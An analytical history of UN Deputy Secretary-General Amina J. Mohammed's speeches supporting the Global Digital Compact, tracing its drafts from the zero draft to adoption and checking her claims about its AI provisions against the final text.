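# Amina J. Mohammed's advocacy for the UN Global Digital Compact, 2023–2024

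## Mohammed's office and the negotiation of the Compact

Amina J. Mohammed has been Deputy Secretary-General, the second-ranking official of the United Nations, since February 2017. In 2023 and 2024 she spoke in favour of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, including on artificial intelligence (AI). The UN's member states adopted it on 22 September 2024.

Mohammed is the fifth Deputy Secretary-General of the UN, according to the United Nations' biographical page *Amina J. Mohammed*. She joined the UN in 2012 as an adviser to Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, and led the process that produced the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 to meet by 2030. She later served as Nigeria's environment minister. As Deputy Secretary-General, she also chairs the UN Sustainable Development Group, the forum in which UN bodies coordinate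 their development work in 162 countries and territories. She therefore came to AI from development policy, and the work she already ran was close to one of the Compact's main aims, closing the "digital divide" between people who have internet access, skills and computing power and people who do not.

The UN General Assembly created the post of Deputy Secretary-General in December 1997 through a reform resolution, *Renewing the United Nations* (1998). The Deputy helps the Secretary-General manage the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and acts for him at headquarters when he is away. She also helps him keep the UN's many programmes consistent with one another and strengthen the organisation as a centre for development policy, represents him at conferences, and takes on other assignments he gives her. All of this authority is delegated, so when Mohammed urged governments to agree on the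 Compact, she did so as the Secretary-General's deputy. She had no vote, because only member states vote in the General Assembly, and she was not in charge of drafting. The Assembly's President appointed two ambassadors, the "co-facilitators", to run the negotiations and draft the text. Her speeches are therefore good evidence of what the UN leadership wanted governments to hear, but not of how any given sentence got into the text.

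Mohammed was still Deputy Secretary-General on 30 November 2026, when ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, received her in Abuja. Her term cannot outlast that of Secretary-General António Guterres, which ends on 31 December. Deen (2026) reported in *Come January, Will the UN Remain Virtually Headless?* that the Security Council had held ten straw polls without settling on a successor, and that people at UN headquarters were discussing Mohammed as a possible interim head.

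### Where the Compact came from, and whether it binds anyone

Guterres proposed the compact in *Our Common Agenda*, his September 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. The report responded to a promise member states had made in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, to improve digital cooperation. According to Digital Watch's policy-monitoring page *Global Digital Compact*, he suggested that governments, companies and civil society prepare a compact of shared digital principles for agreement at a Summit of the Future. His list of issues began with connecting people who were still offline and included AI regulation. The United Nations' *An Open, Safe & Secure Digital Future for All* also lists as background a 2019 report by a panel on digital cooperation and a "roadmap" that Guterres issued in 2020.

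Guterres made the full case in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), published in May of that year. He reported that 5.3 billion people were online and 2.7 billion were not, and that 89 per cent of Europeans used the internet, against 21 per cent of women in low-income countries. He asked for cooperation on closing that divide and advancing the SDGs, on making online space open and safe, and on governing AI. He complained that private companies were building AI while governments lagged behind, and wrote that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He proposed a high-level advisory body on AI, among other measures, and appointed it later in 2023.

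The Compact is not a treaty and does not legally bind any government. The General Assembly adopted it as an annex to the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1), the main outcome document of the Summit of the Future. Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to members, except on the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget.

Supporters and opponents both called the Pact a declaration. UN staff called it a "landmark declaration" in the United Nations' news report of 22 September (2024). Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the Assembly that it was "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that", and that it did not automatically create new mandates or obligations for states (verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting*, 2024). Russia had an obvious interest in playing the document down, but Vershinin was right that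 it created no new legal duties.

Governments still argued over how firm the wording should be. In *Democracy as the foundation for a Global Digital Compact*, a commentary for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, De Campos Mello Grijns (2024) reported that several states had asked to remove or change legally binding terms. He wanted more such terms, especially on human rights. Firmer wording would have made the Compact politically harder to ignore, though it would still have been an Assembly resolution rather than a treaty.

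The Compact had practical consequences inside the UN. Just before its adoption, a Secretariat official told the Assembly that two of its requests would need extra money in 2025. He could not yet estimate the cost of others, including the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, because governments had not decided how these would work.

### The drafts, October 2022 to September 2024

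The Assembly had decided in September 2022 that governments would agree on the Pact in advance, by consensus. In October 2022, the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators for the Compact. The United Nations' timeline *Global Digital Compact* shows that they spent the first half of 2023 on consultations, including eight thematic sessions between 27 March and 14 June. The session on the morning of 25 May covered AI and other emerging technologies.

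Zambia replaced Rwanda on 10 October 2023, and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia led the work from then on. They held two rounds of consultations in early 2024, the first on 12 and 13 February and the second on 29 February and 1 March. The first day of each round was for governments and the second for outside groups. For the second round they circulated an outline of the Compact's possible structure and took written comments on it until 8 March, shortly before drafting began.

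- 1 April 2024: the zero draft, the first full text. Francis (2024), then President of the Assembly, sent it to governments and announced its presentation for 5 April.
- 2 and 3 May: the first reading. Eneström and Milambo (2024) wrote afterwards that many delegations considered the draft a solid basis for negotiation. IISD (2024), a research institute that follows UN talks, had expected the reading to begin on 12 April, but the co-facilitators' letter mentions only the May dates.
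- 15 May: Rev. 1, the first revision. The co-facilitators scheduled a section-by-section reading for 6 and 7 June.
- 26 June: Rev. 2. In the United Nations' letter of 3 June (2024) the co-facilitators had hoped to circulate it before 20 June. The Digital Watch summary *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) found softer language in some places and firmer language in others, with several changes to the AI provisions. Governments discussed this version from 1 to 3 July, according to IISD's *Talks Advance on Global Digital Compact, Declaration on Future Generations* (2024).
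- 11 July: the date on Rev. 3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). By this stage the Compact had five objectives, the last of them to enhance international governance of AI.
- 27 August: Rev. 4.
- 6 September: the text that the co-facilitators handed to the President of the Assembly.

The long gap in July and August arose because governments objected to Rev. 3. The co-facilitators had put it to them under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. Delegations had 72 hours, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), and the deadline was the afternoon of 16 July. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). De Campos Mello Grijns reported that the objections affected 35 paragraphs, including some of the Compact's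 principles and objectives. The co-facilitators then approached ambassadors one by one about the disputed passages and planned to resume group consultations on 19 August.

Outsiders could see little of the negotiation. Rev. 3 was not yet public when a coalition of advocacy groups published the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (Derechos Digitales, 2024) on 19 July. The DNS Research Federation, which studies internet policy, complained in *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) that only governments had taken part in the negotiation since July. An unofficial copy of Rev. 4 became available on 28 August.

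In a mailing-list thread among internet-policy specialists (Alexander, 2024, *Latest on GDC*), the US State Department official Justin Fair wrote that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs of Rev. 4 in the version of 6 September. One change weakened the language on internet shutdowns, and the other replaced a single word. Fair added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were busy with the Pact. Negotiations on the Pact continued until the eve of the summit.

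When Mohammed praised the Compact in the spring of 2024, its text was still under negotiation, so it is fair to compare her remarks with the draft as it stood then. By mid-September, she could speak about a nearly settled text.

### The vote on 22 September

Adoption was still in some doubt when the Assembly met on Sunday, 22 September. Vershinin introduced an amendment on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua. It would have added language against UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", as quoted in the United Nations' press account *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. It also included a call to avoid duplicated work and stressed that decisions at the UN belong to governments, which UN staff took as an attempt to play down the role of civil society and companies.

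The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Rule 74 of the Assembly's procedures allows two delegations to speak for such a motion and two against, followed by an immediate vote. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion; Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, and Belarus opposed it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against the motion. China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

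The President, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, then asked whether he could assume that the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact with its annexes. Nobody called for a vote, and the Assembly adopted it.

The figure of 143 is the number of states that declined to consider Russia's amendment. No count exists of states in favour of the Compact. The UN's phrase "by consensus" accurately describes the adoption procedure, but does not mean that everyone agreed. Vershinin had warned that without the amendment Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. He objected in particular to the provisions on disarmament, non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office, and did not mention AI.

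He also claimed that delegations had never sat down to negotiate the Pact section by section. Whether or not that was true of the Pact, it is hard to square with the reading of the Compact that Eneström and Milambo had scheduled for June. Mexico answered that Russia's text had never come up in the negotiations. Venezuela insisted that the substance of the text had come up and that the drafters had ignored it. The public record does not settle that dispute, because much of the bargaining took place in private.

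### What a speech text can show

Most of the evidence about Mohammed's advocacy consists of speeches, and some of the published texts are more reliable than others as records of what was said. The UN often publishes a speech "as prepared for delivery", which means that the speaker's office released the script. The speaker may have cut or added passages at the podium. An official script may also go unused. On the morning of the vote, Guterres had three ready, for adoption, rejection and an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. A text labelled "As Delivered", such as Yang (2024), *PGA Remarks at the Closing Segment of the Summit of the Future*, should be closer to the words spoken.

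Senior officials commonly work from drafts by their staff, and the published texts of their speeches seldom name the writer. A sentence in one of Mohammed's speeches is good evidence of her public position, but much weaker evidence of a personal conviction or of a priority that set her apart from Guterres.

Summaries and transcripts also differ in wording. Vershinin's remark about dissatisfaction with the Pact exists in three English versions from the same morning. In the Assembly's verbatim record, he says that no UN member "is satisfied with the text". In the UN's press account, he says that "no one is happy with this text", and in ABC News's report he refers to "this pact". The general meaning is the same in all three, but they would not support an argument that depended on the exact word.

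AI-generated records need even more care. Digital Watch used an AI system to produce its *Global Digital Compact* session report (2024) on the consultation of 29 February, and warned readers that it could not guarantee accuracy. The report misnames the co-facilitators as "Ambassador Djula" and "Ambassador Ennerström". The site's general page on the Compact lists the final co-facilitators as Rwanda and Zambia in one timeline entry, but correctly as Sweden and Zambia elsewhere. A recording or an official letter, where one exists, is a better source for names, dates and quotations.

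Similar wording in Mohammed's speeches and the Compact is the hardest evidence to interpret. It might reflect her influence on the negotiators, but she and the co-facilitators could also have both drawn on the policy brief that Guterres published before the drafting began.

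## Her speeches on AI before the Compact was agreed

Mohammed made most of her argument about AI before the Compact had a text. In her 2020 *Deputy Secretary-General's video message* to an event on AI and the SDGs, she said that AI could speed progress by improving decisions and using resources more efficiently, but that it could also perpetuate bias and that people could deliberately use it to violate human rights. In April 2021, in *With Almost Half of World's Population Still Offline*, she told the General Assembly that no single country or company should steer the digital future. In 2023 and 2024, she mostly adapted these points to new audiences and linked them to the Compact.

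### March 2023: data that leaves out women

On 7 March 2023, Mohammed addressed a ministerial meeting of the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN body where governments negotiate on women's rights. In *While Transforming the World, Digital Technology ‘Can Only Do Half the Job’*, she asked for action on women's internet access, digital skills and online safety, and on what she called inclusive innovation. She did not mention the Compact, although the co-facilitators' thematic sessions on it began twenty days later.

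Mohammed raised AI when discussing innovation. She said that algorithms often rely on data that excludes women and girls, so "discrimination is built in from the start". This can happen without anyone intending it, because a machine-learning system picks up patterns from past examples. If a bank trains one on the repayment records of customers who were mostly men, the system has little data for judging a woman's loan application, and it may treat whatever was typical of the men as a sign of a good borrower.

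Mohammed's remedy was data sets that are "inclusive and diverse, reflecting the society we want". Data can be inclusive without reflecting that society. A data set can include women in exact proportion to their numbers and still record that they are paid less, and a system trained on it will learn that pattern. For data to reflect the society "we want", somebody has to correct the record and decide what to correct it towards, and Mohammed did not say who would do this.

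She also said that women were 21 per cent less likely than men to be online, rising to 52 per cent in the least developed countries, and that their exclusion had cost low- and middle-income countries an estimated $1 trillion in output over a decade. The 21 per cent looks too high for the world as a whole. According to a UN news story carried by Scoop, a New Zealand site, in July 2025, 65 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men used the internet in 2024, which makes women about 7 per cent less likely to be online. Two years of progress are unlikely to explain so large a difference, so she was probably using older data or another survey. Both sources show a gap, and it is much wider in Africa, where 34 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men used the internet, according to the same story.

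The gap in access and the bias in data are connected, though Mohammed did not say so. People who are offline leave few digital records, so systems trained on those records have little information about them. Getting more women online would in time also improve the data.

### September 2023: the digital divide and the EU's money

In *Video message* (2023), addressed to the governing council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, Mohammed said the UN had "a crucial role to play" in dealing with the challenges of AI. She argued that innovation based on ethics and human rights would allow equitable access to the benefits. She later spoke on digital policy on the day before the UN's September 2023 summit on the SDGs in New York, and again on its first day.

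On 17 September she opened SDG Digital, an event run by ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Most of her speech, *Deputy Secretary-General's remarks at the Opening of SDG Digital*, was about how far behind the SDGs were. On current trends, she said, 575 million people would still be in extreme poverty in 2030 and 84 million children would be out of school. She gave AI one sentence, on tracking, managing and even predicting public health crises. Her hosts made a bolder case for technology in UNDP's *Digital technologies directly benefit 70 percent of SDG targets* (2023), which counts the targets that technology could help with. The count covers all digital technology and does not estimate how much sooner any target would be met.

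Mohammed said that day that the Compact "sets out principles, objectives, and actions" for an "open, free, secure, and human-centered digital future", although no draft would exist for another six months. Her words come almost unchanged from the United Nations policy brief that Guterres had published in May, which described what a Compact would do.

The next day she spoke at an event on Global Gateway, the European Union's programme for investment abroad. Almost 3 billion people, "mostly in Least Developed Countries", still lacked internet access, she said in *Deputy Secretary-General's remarks at the SDG Summit* (2023). She had rounded up generously, since Guterres had given 2.7 billion in May and the co-facilitators gave 2.6 billion in the United Nations zero draft the following April. She was also wrong about where most of these people lived. The countries that the UN classes as least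 developed had only about 1.1 billion inhabitants between them, so most people without internet access must have lived elsewhere, many in larger and somewhat richer countries such as India. Guterres's brief contains the same mistake, and she or her staff may have taken it from there.

She thanked the EU for giving 30 million euros to the Joint SDG Fund, which pays for development work that UN country teams do with governments. The money was for a "window" she had launched the day before to fund digital projects, such as online public services and digital finance. She had called such funds "catalytic", which they would need to be, because 30 million euros is only about one cent for each person offline. For comparison, Guterres had proposed a target of $100 billion in pledges by 2030 for an ITU coalition that works on connectivity.

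On AI, Mohammed asked for "innovative and agile governance" that built on lessons from the EU. "Agile governance", also a heading in Guterres's brief, usually means rules that regulators can revise quickly as a technology changes. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act and had no experience of enforcing it, so her mention of the EU was probably in part a courtesy to a donor. She also urged all countries to engage with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which was about to start work.

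Her sharpest line was that "a small number of wealthy countries and companies" must not widen the digital divide. She named none of them, but Guterres had named the United States and China in a footnote to his brief, citing UN figures from 2021 showing that they had half of the world's largest data centres, 70 per cent of its AI talent and almost 90 per cent of the market value of the biggest digital platforms. She was more modest about the Compact than she had been the previous day, saying that it "can outline shared principles".

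According to Arab News' *AI needs ‘guardrails’* (2023), she told reporters a week later, on 26 September, that AI had "massive potential" for health, industry, cities and education but needed guardrails, and that everyone was saying the UN was the place to discuss them. She did not describe the guardrails. Governments were also preparing to discuss AI outside the UN, at the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted five weeks later.

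### The speech of 7 May 2024

Mohammed made her fullest statement on AI in this period on 7 May 2024, when she opened a special meeting of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN organ that coordinates economic and social work. Governments had finished their first reading of the zero draft four days earlier, and Rev. 1 followed eight days later. Her speech was short; ECOSOC's draft programme, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2024), allotted ten minutes to her and the Council's president, Paula Narváez of Chile, together. Two panels followed, and Google's head of government affairs sat on the first.

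The UN Sustainable Development Group published the text as *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*. She began by saying that the SDGs were "woefully off track". She said AI could speed up progress on them if people applied it safely, and that it was already saving energy, improving medical diagnosis, monitoring biodiversity and widening access to education, but she gave no figures or cases. She warned that AI could also displace jobs, exploit gaps in global governance, and worsen bias, discrimination and misinformation, all "on a monumental scale". She therefore wanted both creators and users of AI systems to be accountable, and she set out four requirements.

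- Equity: countries should have fair access to AI tools and to what those tools depend on, meaning good data and computing power. She also asked for training and technology transfer, so that the benefits did not all go to "those who are already way ahead".
- Access: by this she mostly meant skills, including lifelong learning, retraining for workers and training for government officials. Governments should invest in digital infrastructure and promote locally generated data. Her example was a "data commons", a pool of data that many users share.
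- Ethics and transparency: current models and data sets have bias and discrimination "baked into them", she said, and nobody should simply hope that they will "rescue the SDGs". This was her argument of March 2023, widened from women to everyone. She asked for more inclusive data and more diverse developers, but added nothing about what developers should disclose.
- Effective governance: she asked for "a shared sense of responsibility", and later in the speech for common standards, harmonised regulation and human rights at the core.

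Mohammed discussed the Compact under governance. She welcomed "the urgency and ambition of the zero draft", asked for "more ambition, not less", and urged governments to look beyond narrow national interests. The words "not less" suggest that she expected governments to try to weaken the draft. She did not say which parts should go further, so her appeal gave negotiators little to act on. The co-facilitators had included concrete proposals on AI in the zero draft, such as a scientific panel reporting every six months, a yearly global dialogue, and a fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. She mentioned none of them, although the fund would have paid for data sets, computing capacity and training, which was close to what she asked for under equity and access.

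Others had already disagreed about how ambitious the draft was. In an April commentary, South Centre (2024), a research organisation of developing countries, called the proposed scientific panel timely but found that the draft fell short elsewhere. ICT4Peace (2024), a Geneva foundation, doubted that the main deliverables, including the panel's terms of reference and the AI fund, would meet international expectations. It wanted governments to justify each one and avoid duplicating existing UN processes. A government could have agreed with Mohammed about ambition and still shared either organisation's concerns.

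Several of her phrases match the zero draft. The draft called for AI applications that foster diverse cultures and support "locally-generated data", and Mohammed wanted solutions that respect the diversity of cultures and promote "locally generated data". Both said that an "open, safe, and secure digital future" depends on international cooperation. In September 2023 she had instead used "open, free, secure", the wording in Guterres's brief. The draft was five weeks old when she spoke, so her speech almost certainly took the wording from it, unless the same staff worked on both. In either case, the match is not evidence that she influenced the draft.

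ECOSOC's informal summary (2024) confirms that she covered AI's benefits, its harms and the need for accountability. It does not mention her appeal on the Compact, though it records that Narváez referred to the negotiations. The appeal may have been left out for brevity, but the published script is then the only evidence that she made it.

Eight days later the co-facilitators changed the AI objective from governing emerging technologies to enhancing their international governance, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). The new wording was, if anything, more cautious. In the United Nations' *Latest Statements*, none of the titles of Mohammed's statements between 27 June and 21 September 2024 mentions AI or the Compact, though she may have touched on either in speeches about other things. She returned to AI in a September message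 on capacity-building.

### Would wider access reduce the harms?

Mohammed's argument is coherent if AI is primarily a means to achieve the SDGs. On that view, a country without AI loses a chance to catch up, and a central danger is that the countries already ahead will take all the gains. This explains why she puts equity and access first in her 7 May speech, and why most of its practical detail concerns infrastructure, skills and data.

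Wider access helps with that danger, but it does less about the other harms she listed and could make some of them worse, such as job losses. A clerk who learns to use an AI system may become more employable, as Mohammed hoped, but the clerk's employer can use the same system and may decide it needs fewer clerks. Retraining helps only if there are other jobs. Mohammed expected AI to create new ones but did not say how many or where.

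Misinformation is a harder problem for her argument. In his policy brief, Guterres had blamed it on AI's ability to produce believable content cheaply and in bulk, and wider access to AI would also give that ability to more people who want to deceive. None of her four requirements addresses this directly, though digital education might make audiences harder to fool.

The effect of wider access on bias depends largely on the kind of access. If a health ministry uses a diagnostic system that developers trained on patients in other countries, the system's errors spread to a new population. Local researchers can correct some of those errors if they get the data and computing power to build or adapt a system themselves. Mohammed asked for both kinds of access without distinguishing between them. ECOSOC (2024) came closer to making the distinction in its concept note for the meeting, where it warned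 that widespread adoption of AI in development work could deepen inequality without safeguards, and said that people and institutions in developing countries should be able to create their own technologies.

Mohammed said that AI had to be "applied safely", and her remark about biased models warned against handing out existing systems and expecting them to achieve the SDGs. But she did not say which of her requirements should take priority when they conflict. A ministry may have to choose between a somewhat biased diagnostic tool now and a better one in several years, while patients in remote districts see no doctor. The sensible choice depends on how the tool's errors compare with the care those patients currently get. Officials can measure that, but she did not say in the speech how much bias is too much.

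### Enforcement and loss of control

Mohammed said on 7 May that accountability "must be part of the package", but she did not say who would hold companies to account, under what law or with what penalty. The zero draft was not much firmer. It called on technology companies to assess their effects on human rights, provide remedies for abuses and help write industry accountability frameworks with auditable public reports. Governments and other participants would report their progress voluntarily through a website. The draft included no regulator or sanctions, even though Guterres had written in his brief that industry self-regulation was not enough.

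She had reasons to be vague. She had no power over companies, so she could hardly announce penalties for them, especially while governments were negotiating. The South Centre commentary, which favoured regulation more than many governments did, also accepted that a binding agreement on rights in data and AI was unlikely soon. Enforcement would therefore fall to national authorities, and speakers at the ECOSOC meeting said that many countries lacked the technical expertise for it. Her call to train government officials was more relevant to this problem than anything she said about accountability, but she presented it as a matter of skills.

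In her speeches from March 2023 to May 2024, Mohammed also did not mention the risk of losing control of advanced systems. Guterres had asked in his brief for AI to remain "under accountable human control", and had noted that many existing sets of principles require that people be able to shut an AI system down. Mohammed repeated neither point. The harms she named are serious, but all of them can come from systems that people can still switch off. She said on 7 May that "AI safety initiatives" encouraged her, but did not describe any. She also left out military uses, which other speakers raised that afternoon along with deepfakes and election manipulation, according to ECOSOC.

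Her silence on the larger risks is weak evidence about what she believed. She had a few minutes, her audience was concerned with development, and her superior, Guterres, was covering those risks himself. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) reports that he told the General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was an existential threat alongside the climate crisis. Mohammed sounded more alarmed at a panel during the same Assembly session. "It's really exciting, it's scary, and we're not ready," she said, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer and Amina Mohammed on the promise and peril of AI*. Even there, she went on to ask for investment, proper infrastructure, and checks and balances.

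## Her description of the AI commitments compared with the text

Three days after the General Assembly adopted the Compact, Mohammed described its AI provisions in a message to a meeting on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, data and equipment. China and Zambia hosted the meeting at UN headquarters on 25 September 2024, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024). More than 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives. The published text is a script prepared for delivery, but Mohammed was probably there to deliver it, because China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, greeted her by name in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024).

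Mohammed argued in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting* that AI capacity belongs to "a handful of powerful companies – and even fewer countries". She did not name the countries, but Guterres's 2023 brief had named two, the United States and China, one of which was now hosting her. According to a United Nations press release, Guterres had mentioned the same worry about concentration when he welcomed the Advisory Body's final report. Mohammed also said that many countries struggle to get AI tools at all, and that many women and girls lack the schooling that leads to careers in the field. She expected AI to widen existing inequalities if there were no guardrails.

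She also said that the leaders of these companies "are exclusively men". The chief executives of the best-known AI developers were all men, but Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is a woman.

She wanted networks that pool expertise and training data for everyone who needs them, and links between AI centres in different countries. She also listed three proposals from the Advisory Body's report, published the week before: a capacity development network to connect such centres, a global fund on AI for the SDGs, and a global data framework to help local AI industries grow.

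Pooled data would help a university that has capable staff but no suitable training data. It would do less to reduce concentration, because the most capable models also need enormous computing power, which Mohammed had asked for in May but left out in September. A country without its own computers would have to rent them, quite possibly from one of the companies she was criticizing. The Global Digital Compact goes further in two passages she did not cite. Paragraph 8(f) makes "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" a condition of including everyone fairly, and paragraph 62 commits governments to cooperate on affordable computing.

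Most of what Mohammed said about the Compact came from Guterres, who had made the same claims in nearly the same words on 22 September in *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) at the Summit of the Future*. These claims are therefore better evidence of the UN leadership's agreed line than of her own reading of the text. She left out one item on his list, the Global Dialogue, and added a claim about the Advisory Body's recommendations.

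### "The first truly universal agreement"

Mohammed said that the Compact included "the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of Artificial Intelligence". At least three earlier agreements were candidates for that description. One was the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It contains guidelines for national laws and strategies. Six days before the Compact's adoption, UN staff still called the Recommendation "the first global agreement" on human-centric AI in a news story carried by Global Issues, *The push to connect a digitally divided world and counter AI threats* (2024).

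The General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI earlier in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the one in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which ECOSOC (2024) mentioned in its summary of the May meeting. China proposed the other, on capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted unanimously on 1 July, according to the Shanghai government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). The September meeting, where Mohammed presented the Compact as the first universal agreement, was held to carry out China's resolution, which was an earlier universal agreement.

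Her claim can hold in a narrower sense. UNESCO, like the UN, had 193 members in 2021, but they did not include the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, which had left at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023. The two General Assembly resolutions came from the UN's full membership, but neither created an international body for AI. In the Compact, governments undertook to create a panel and a regular dialogue. She could accurately have called the Compact the first agreement in the General Assembly to set up institutions for governing AI. "Truly universal" is still a little strong, given Russia's threat to dissociate itself.

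Governments also weakened their commitment to UNESCO's Recommendation while negotiating the Compact. In the zero draft, they would have promised "to adhere to" it (paragraph 43). Rev. 1 listed it as one of several "voluntary instruments" (paragraph 49), and in the adopted text they only take it "into account" (paragraph 52).

Mohammed did not mention that the Compact leaves out military AI. Paragraph 4 limits all of the Compact's commitments to "the non-military domain". In the zero draft, "non-military" applied only to safety standards that the dialogue would promote (49). The co-facilitators extended it to AI systems in general (49) and to cybersecurity in Rev. 2, then moved it to paragraph 4 in the United Nations text of Rev. 3. Guterres told the summit that governments had committed to steps on lethal autonomous weapons, but those steps are in the Pact, not the Compact. An army and a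 hospital can use the same general-purpose model, and the Compact has no rule for deciding which of its commitments then apply.

### The Scientific Panel and the standards

Mohammed was right that the Compact commits governments to a Scientific Panel. In paragraph 56(a), reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, they committed to establishing an independent panel with "balanced geographic representation" to assess AI's impact, risks and opportunities. In paragraph 57, they left its terms of reference to later negotiations. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the General Assembly agreed on those terms in August 2025.

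Her claim about standards is much weaker. She said that the Compact "represents the first collective effort to reach agreed interoperability standards". Such standards are shared specifications that let separately built systems work together. In AI, they could also let a regulator in one country rely on a safety test done in another. Governments did not agree on any AI standards in the Compact. In paragraph 58, they "call on standards development organizations to collaborate" in developing and promoting them. This was also not the first such effort, since the co-facilitators had asked these organisations in Rev. 1 to build on work that ITU was already doing (55).

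The governments' own role shrank during the negotiations. In Rev. 2 they would have supported "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management" (53). In the adopted text they support interoperability by "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding" (55).

Guterres had called the standards "essential for consistent measurement", so he may have been thinking of data. In paragraph 42, governments committed to develop data standards, basic definitions and classifications by 2030, which would make figures from different countries easier to compare. Although this is a promise of future work, "collective effort" describes it fairly. Mohammed left out his explanation, and most of her listeners at a meeting on AI would have assumed she meant AI standards.

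### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

Mohammed said that the Compact included "many of the recommendations" of the UN AI Advisory Body. The Body made seven recommendations, which the OECD lists by name. Governments did not have to accept them. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Body's report, represents a majority consensus among its members, who served in a personal capacity.

| Recommendation | Corresponding text in the Compact | Outcome |
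|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Commitment to establish one (56a) | Adopted, without a reporting schedule |
| Policy dialogue | Commitment to start a Global Dialogue (56b) | Adopted, without a set frequency |
| AI standards exchange | Call for standards bodies to collaborate (58) | Weakened |
| Capacity development network | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing UN schemes (60–62) | Weakened |
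| Global fund for AI | Request for voluntary financing options (63) | Deferred |
| Global AI data framework | Working group on data governance in general (48) | Deferred |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Request for a proposal for an office covering digital technology (72) | Deferred |

All seven subjects appear in some form, so "many" is defensible if a related passage is enough. Governments committed to do what the Body recommended on only two, and they left out details of both. The Body wanted the panel to publish annual reports and extra ones on emerging risks, according to the United Nations press release on its report. It also wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, according to *The UN unveils plan for AI* from GZERO Media, whose founder, Ian Bremmer, was a rapporteur for the Body.

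Mohammed listed the network, the fund and the data framework, and in the next sentence said that governments had integrated many of the Body's recommendations. This order made the claim more misleading, because governments had adopted none of those three. She then said that the Compact "supports networks and partnerships" for capacity-building, which is accurate about partnerships but somewhat overstates its support for networks.

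The co-facilitators had also included the panel and the dialogue in the zero draft more than five months before the Body published its final report. They may have drawn on the Body's interim report of December 2023, or on the same discussions within the UN. The fund is the only one of the seven for which governments credited the Body by name in the AI section, where they asked Guterres to take the Body's recommendation into account when he proposed ways to raise money.

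### What happened to "more ambition, not less"

In her May speech to ECOSOC, Mohammed welcomed the zero draft and asked governments to be more ambitious. Three of the draft's provisions were especially close to what she wanted, and each changed repeatedly.

- The Panel: in the zero draft it would have reported every six months and given early warning when necessary (49). In the United Nations text of Rev. 1, the co-facilitators widened its subject to all emerging technologies and dropped both the interval and the early warning (53). In the United Nations text of Rev. 2, they returned to AI alone, asked for annual reports and added geographic balance (54). Governments kept the geographic balance in the final text but removed the reports (56).
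- The Dialogue: the zero draft provided for a yearly meeting with experts from civil society, universities, companies and government AI safety institutes (49). Rev. 1 replaced it with a "Contact Group" of government experts (53). The yearly dialogue returned in Rev. 2, but among member states, with written or other input from outsiders (54). In the final text "all relevant stakeholders" take part alongside governments, but the word "annual" is gone, and so is any agenda (56).
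- Funding: the global fund's $100 million target survived from the zero draft (50–51) into Rev. 1 (61). In Rev. 2 the fund remained without a sum (62), and in the final text governments only asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" (63).

The funding provision became less ambitious. The original $100 million was already small. Shared equally among the 130 or so members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, it would have come to roughly $750,000 each. But it gave donors a specific target, and the final text contains nothing comparable.

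The Panel also lost a reporting duty, which mattered because early warning is one of the main reasons to have scientists watch a technology that changes within months. This loss was less final, since governments could still restore the duty when they negotiated the terms of reference. The change to the Dialogue is harder to judge, because companies and civil society gained a firmer place than they had in Rev. 1 or Rev. 2, but the Dialogue lost its guaranteed yearly meeting. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the Compact's wording became increasingly vague as negotiators sought broad consensus. That description fits the provisions on funding and reports better than those on the Dialogue's membership.

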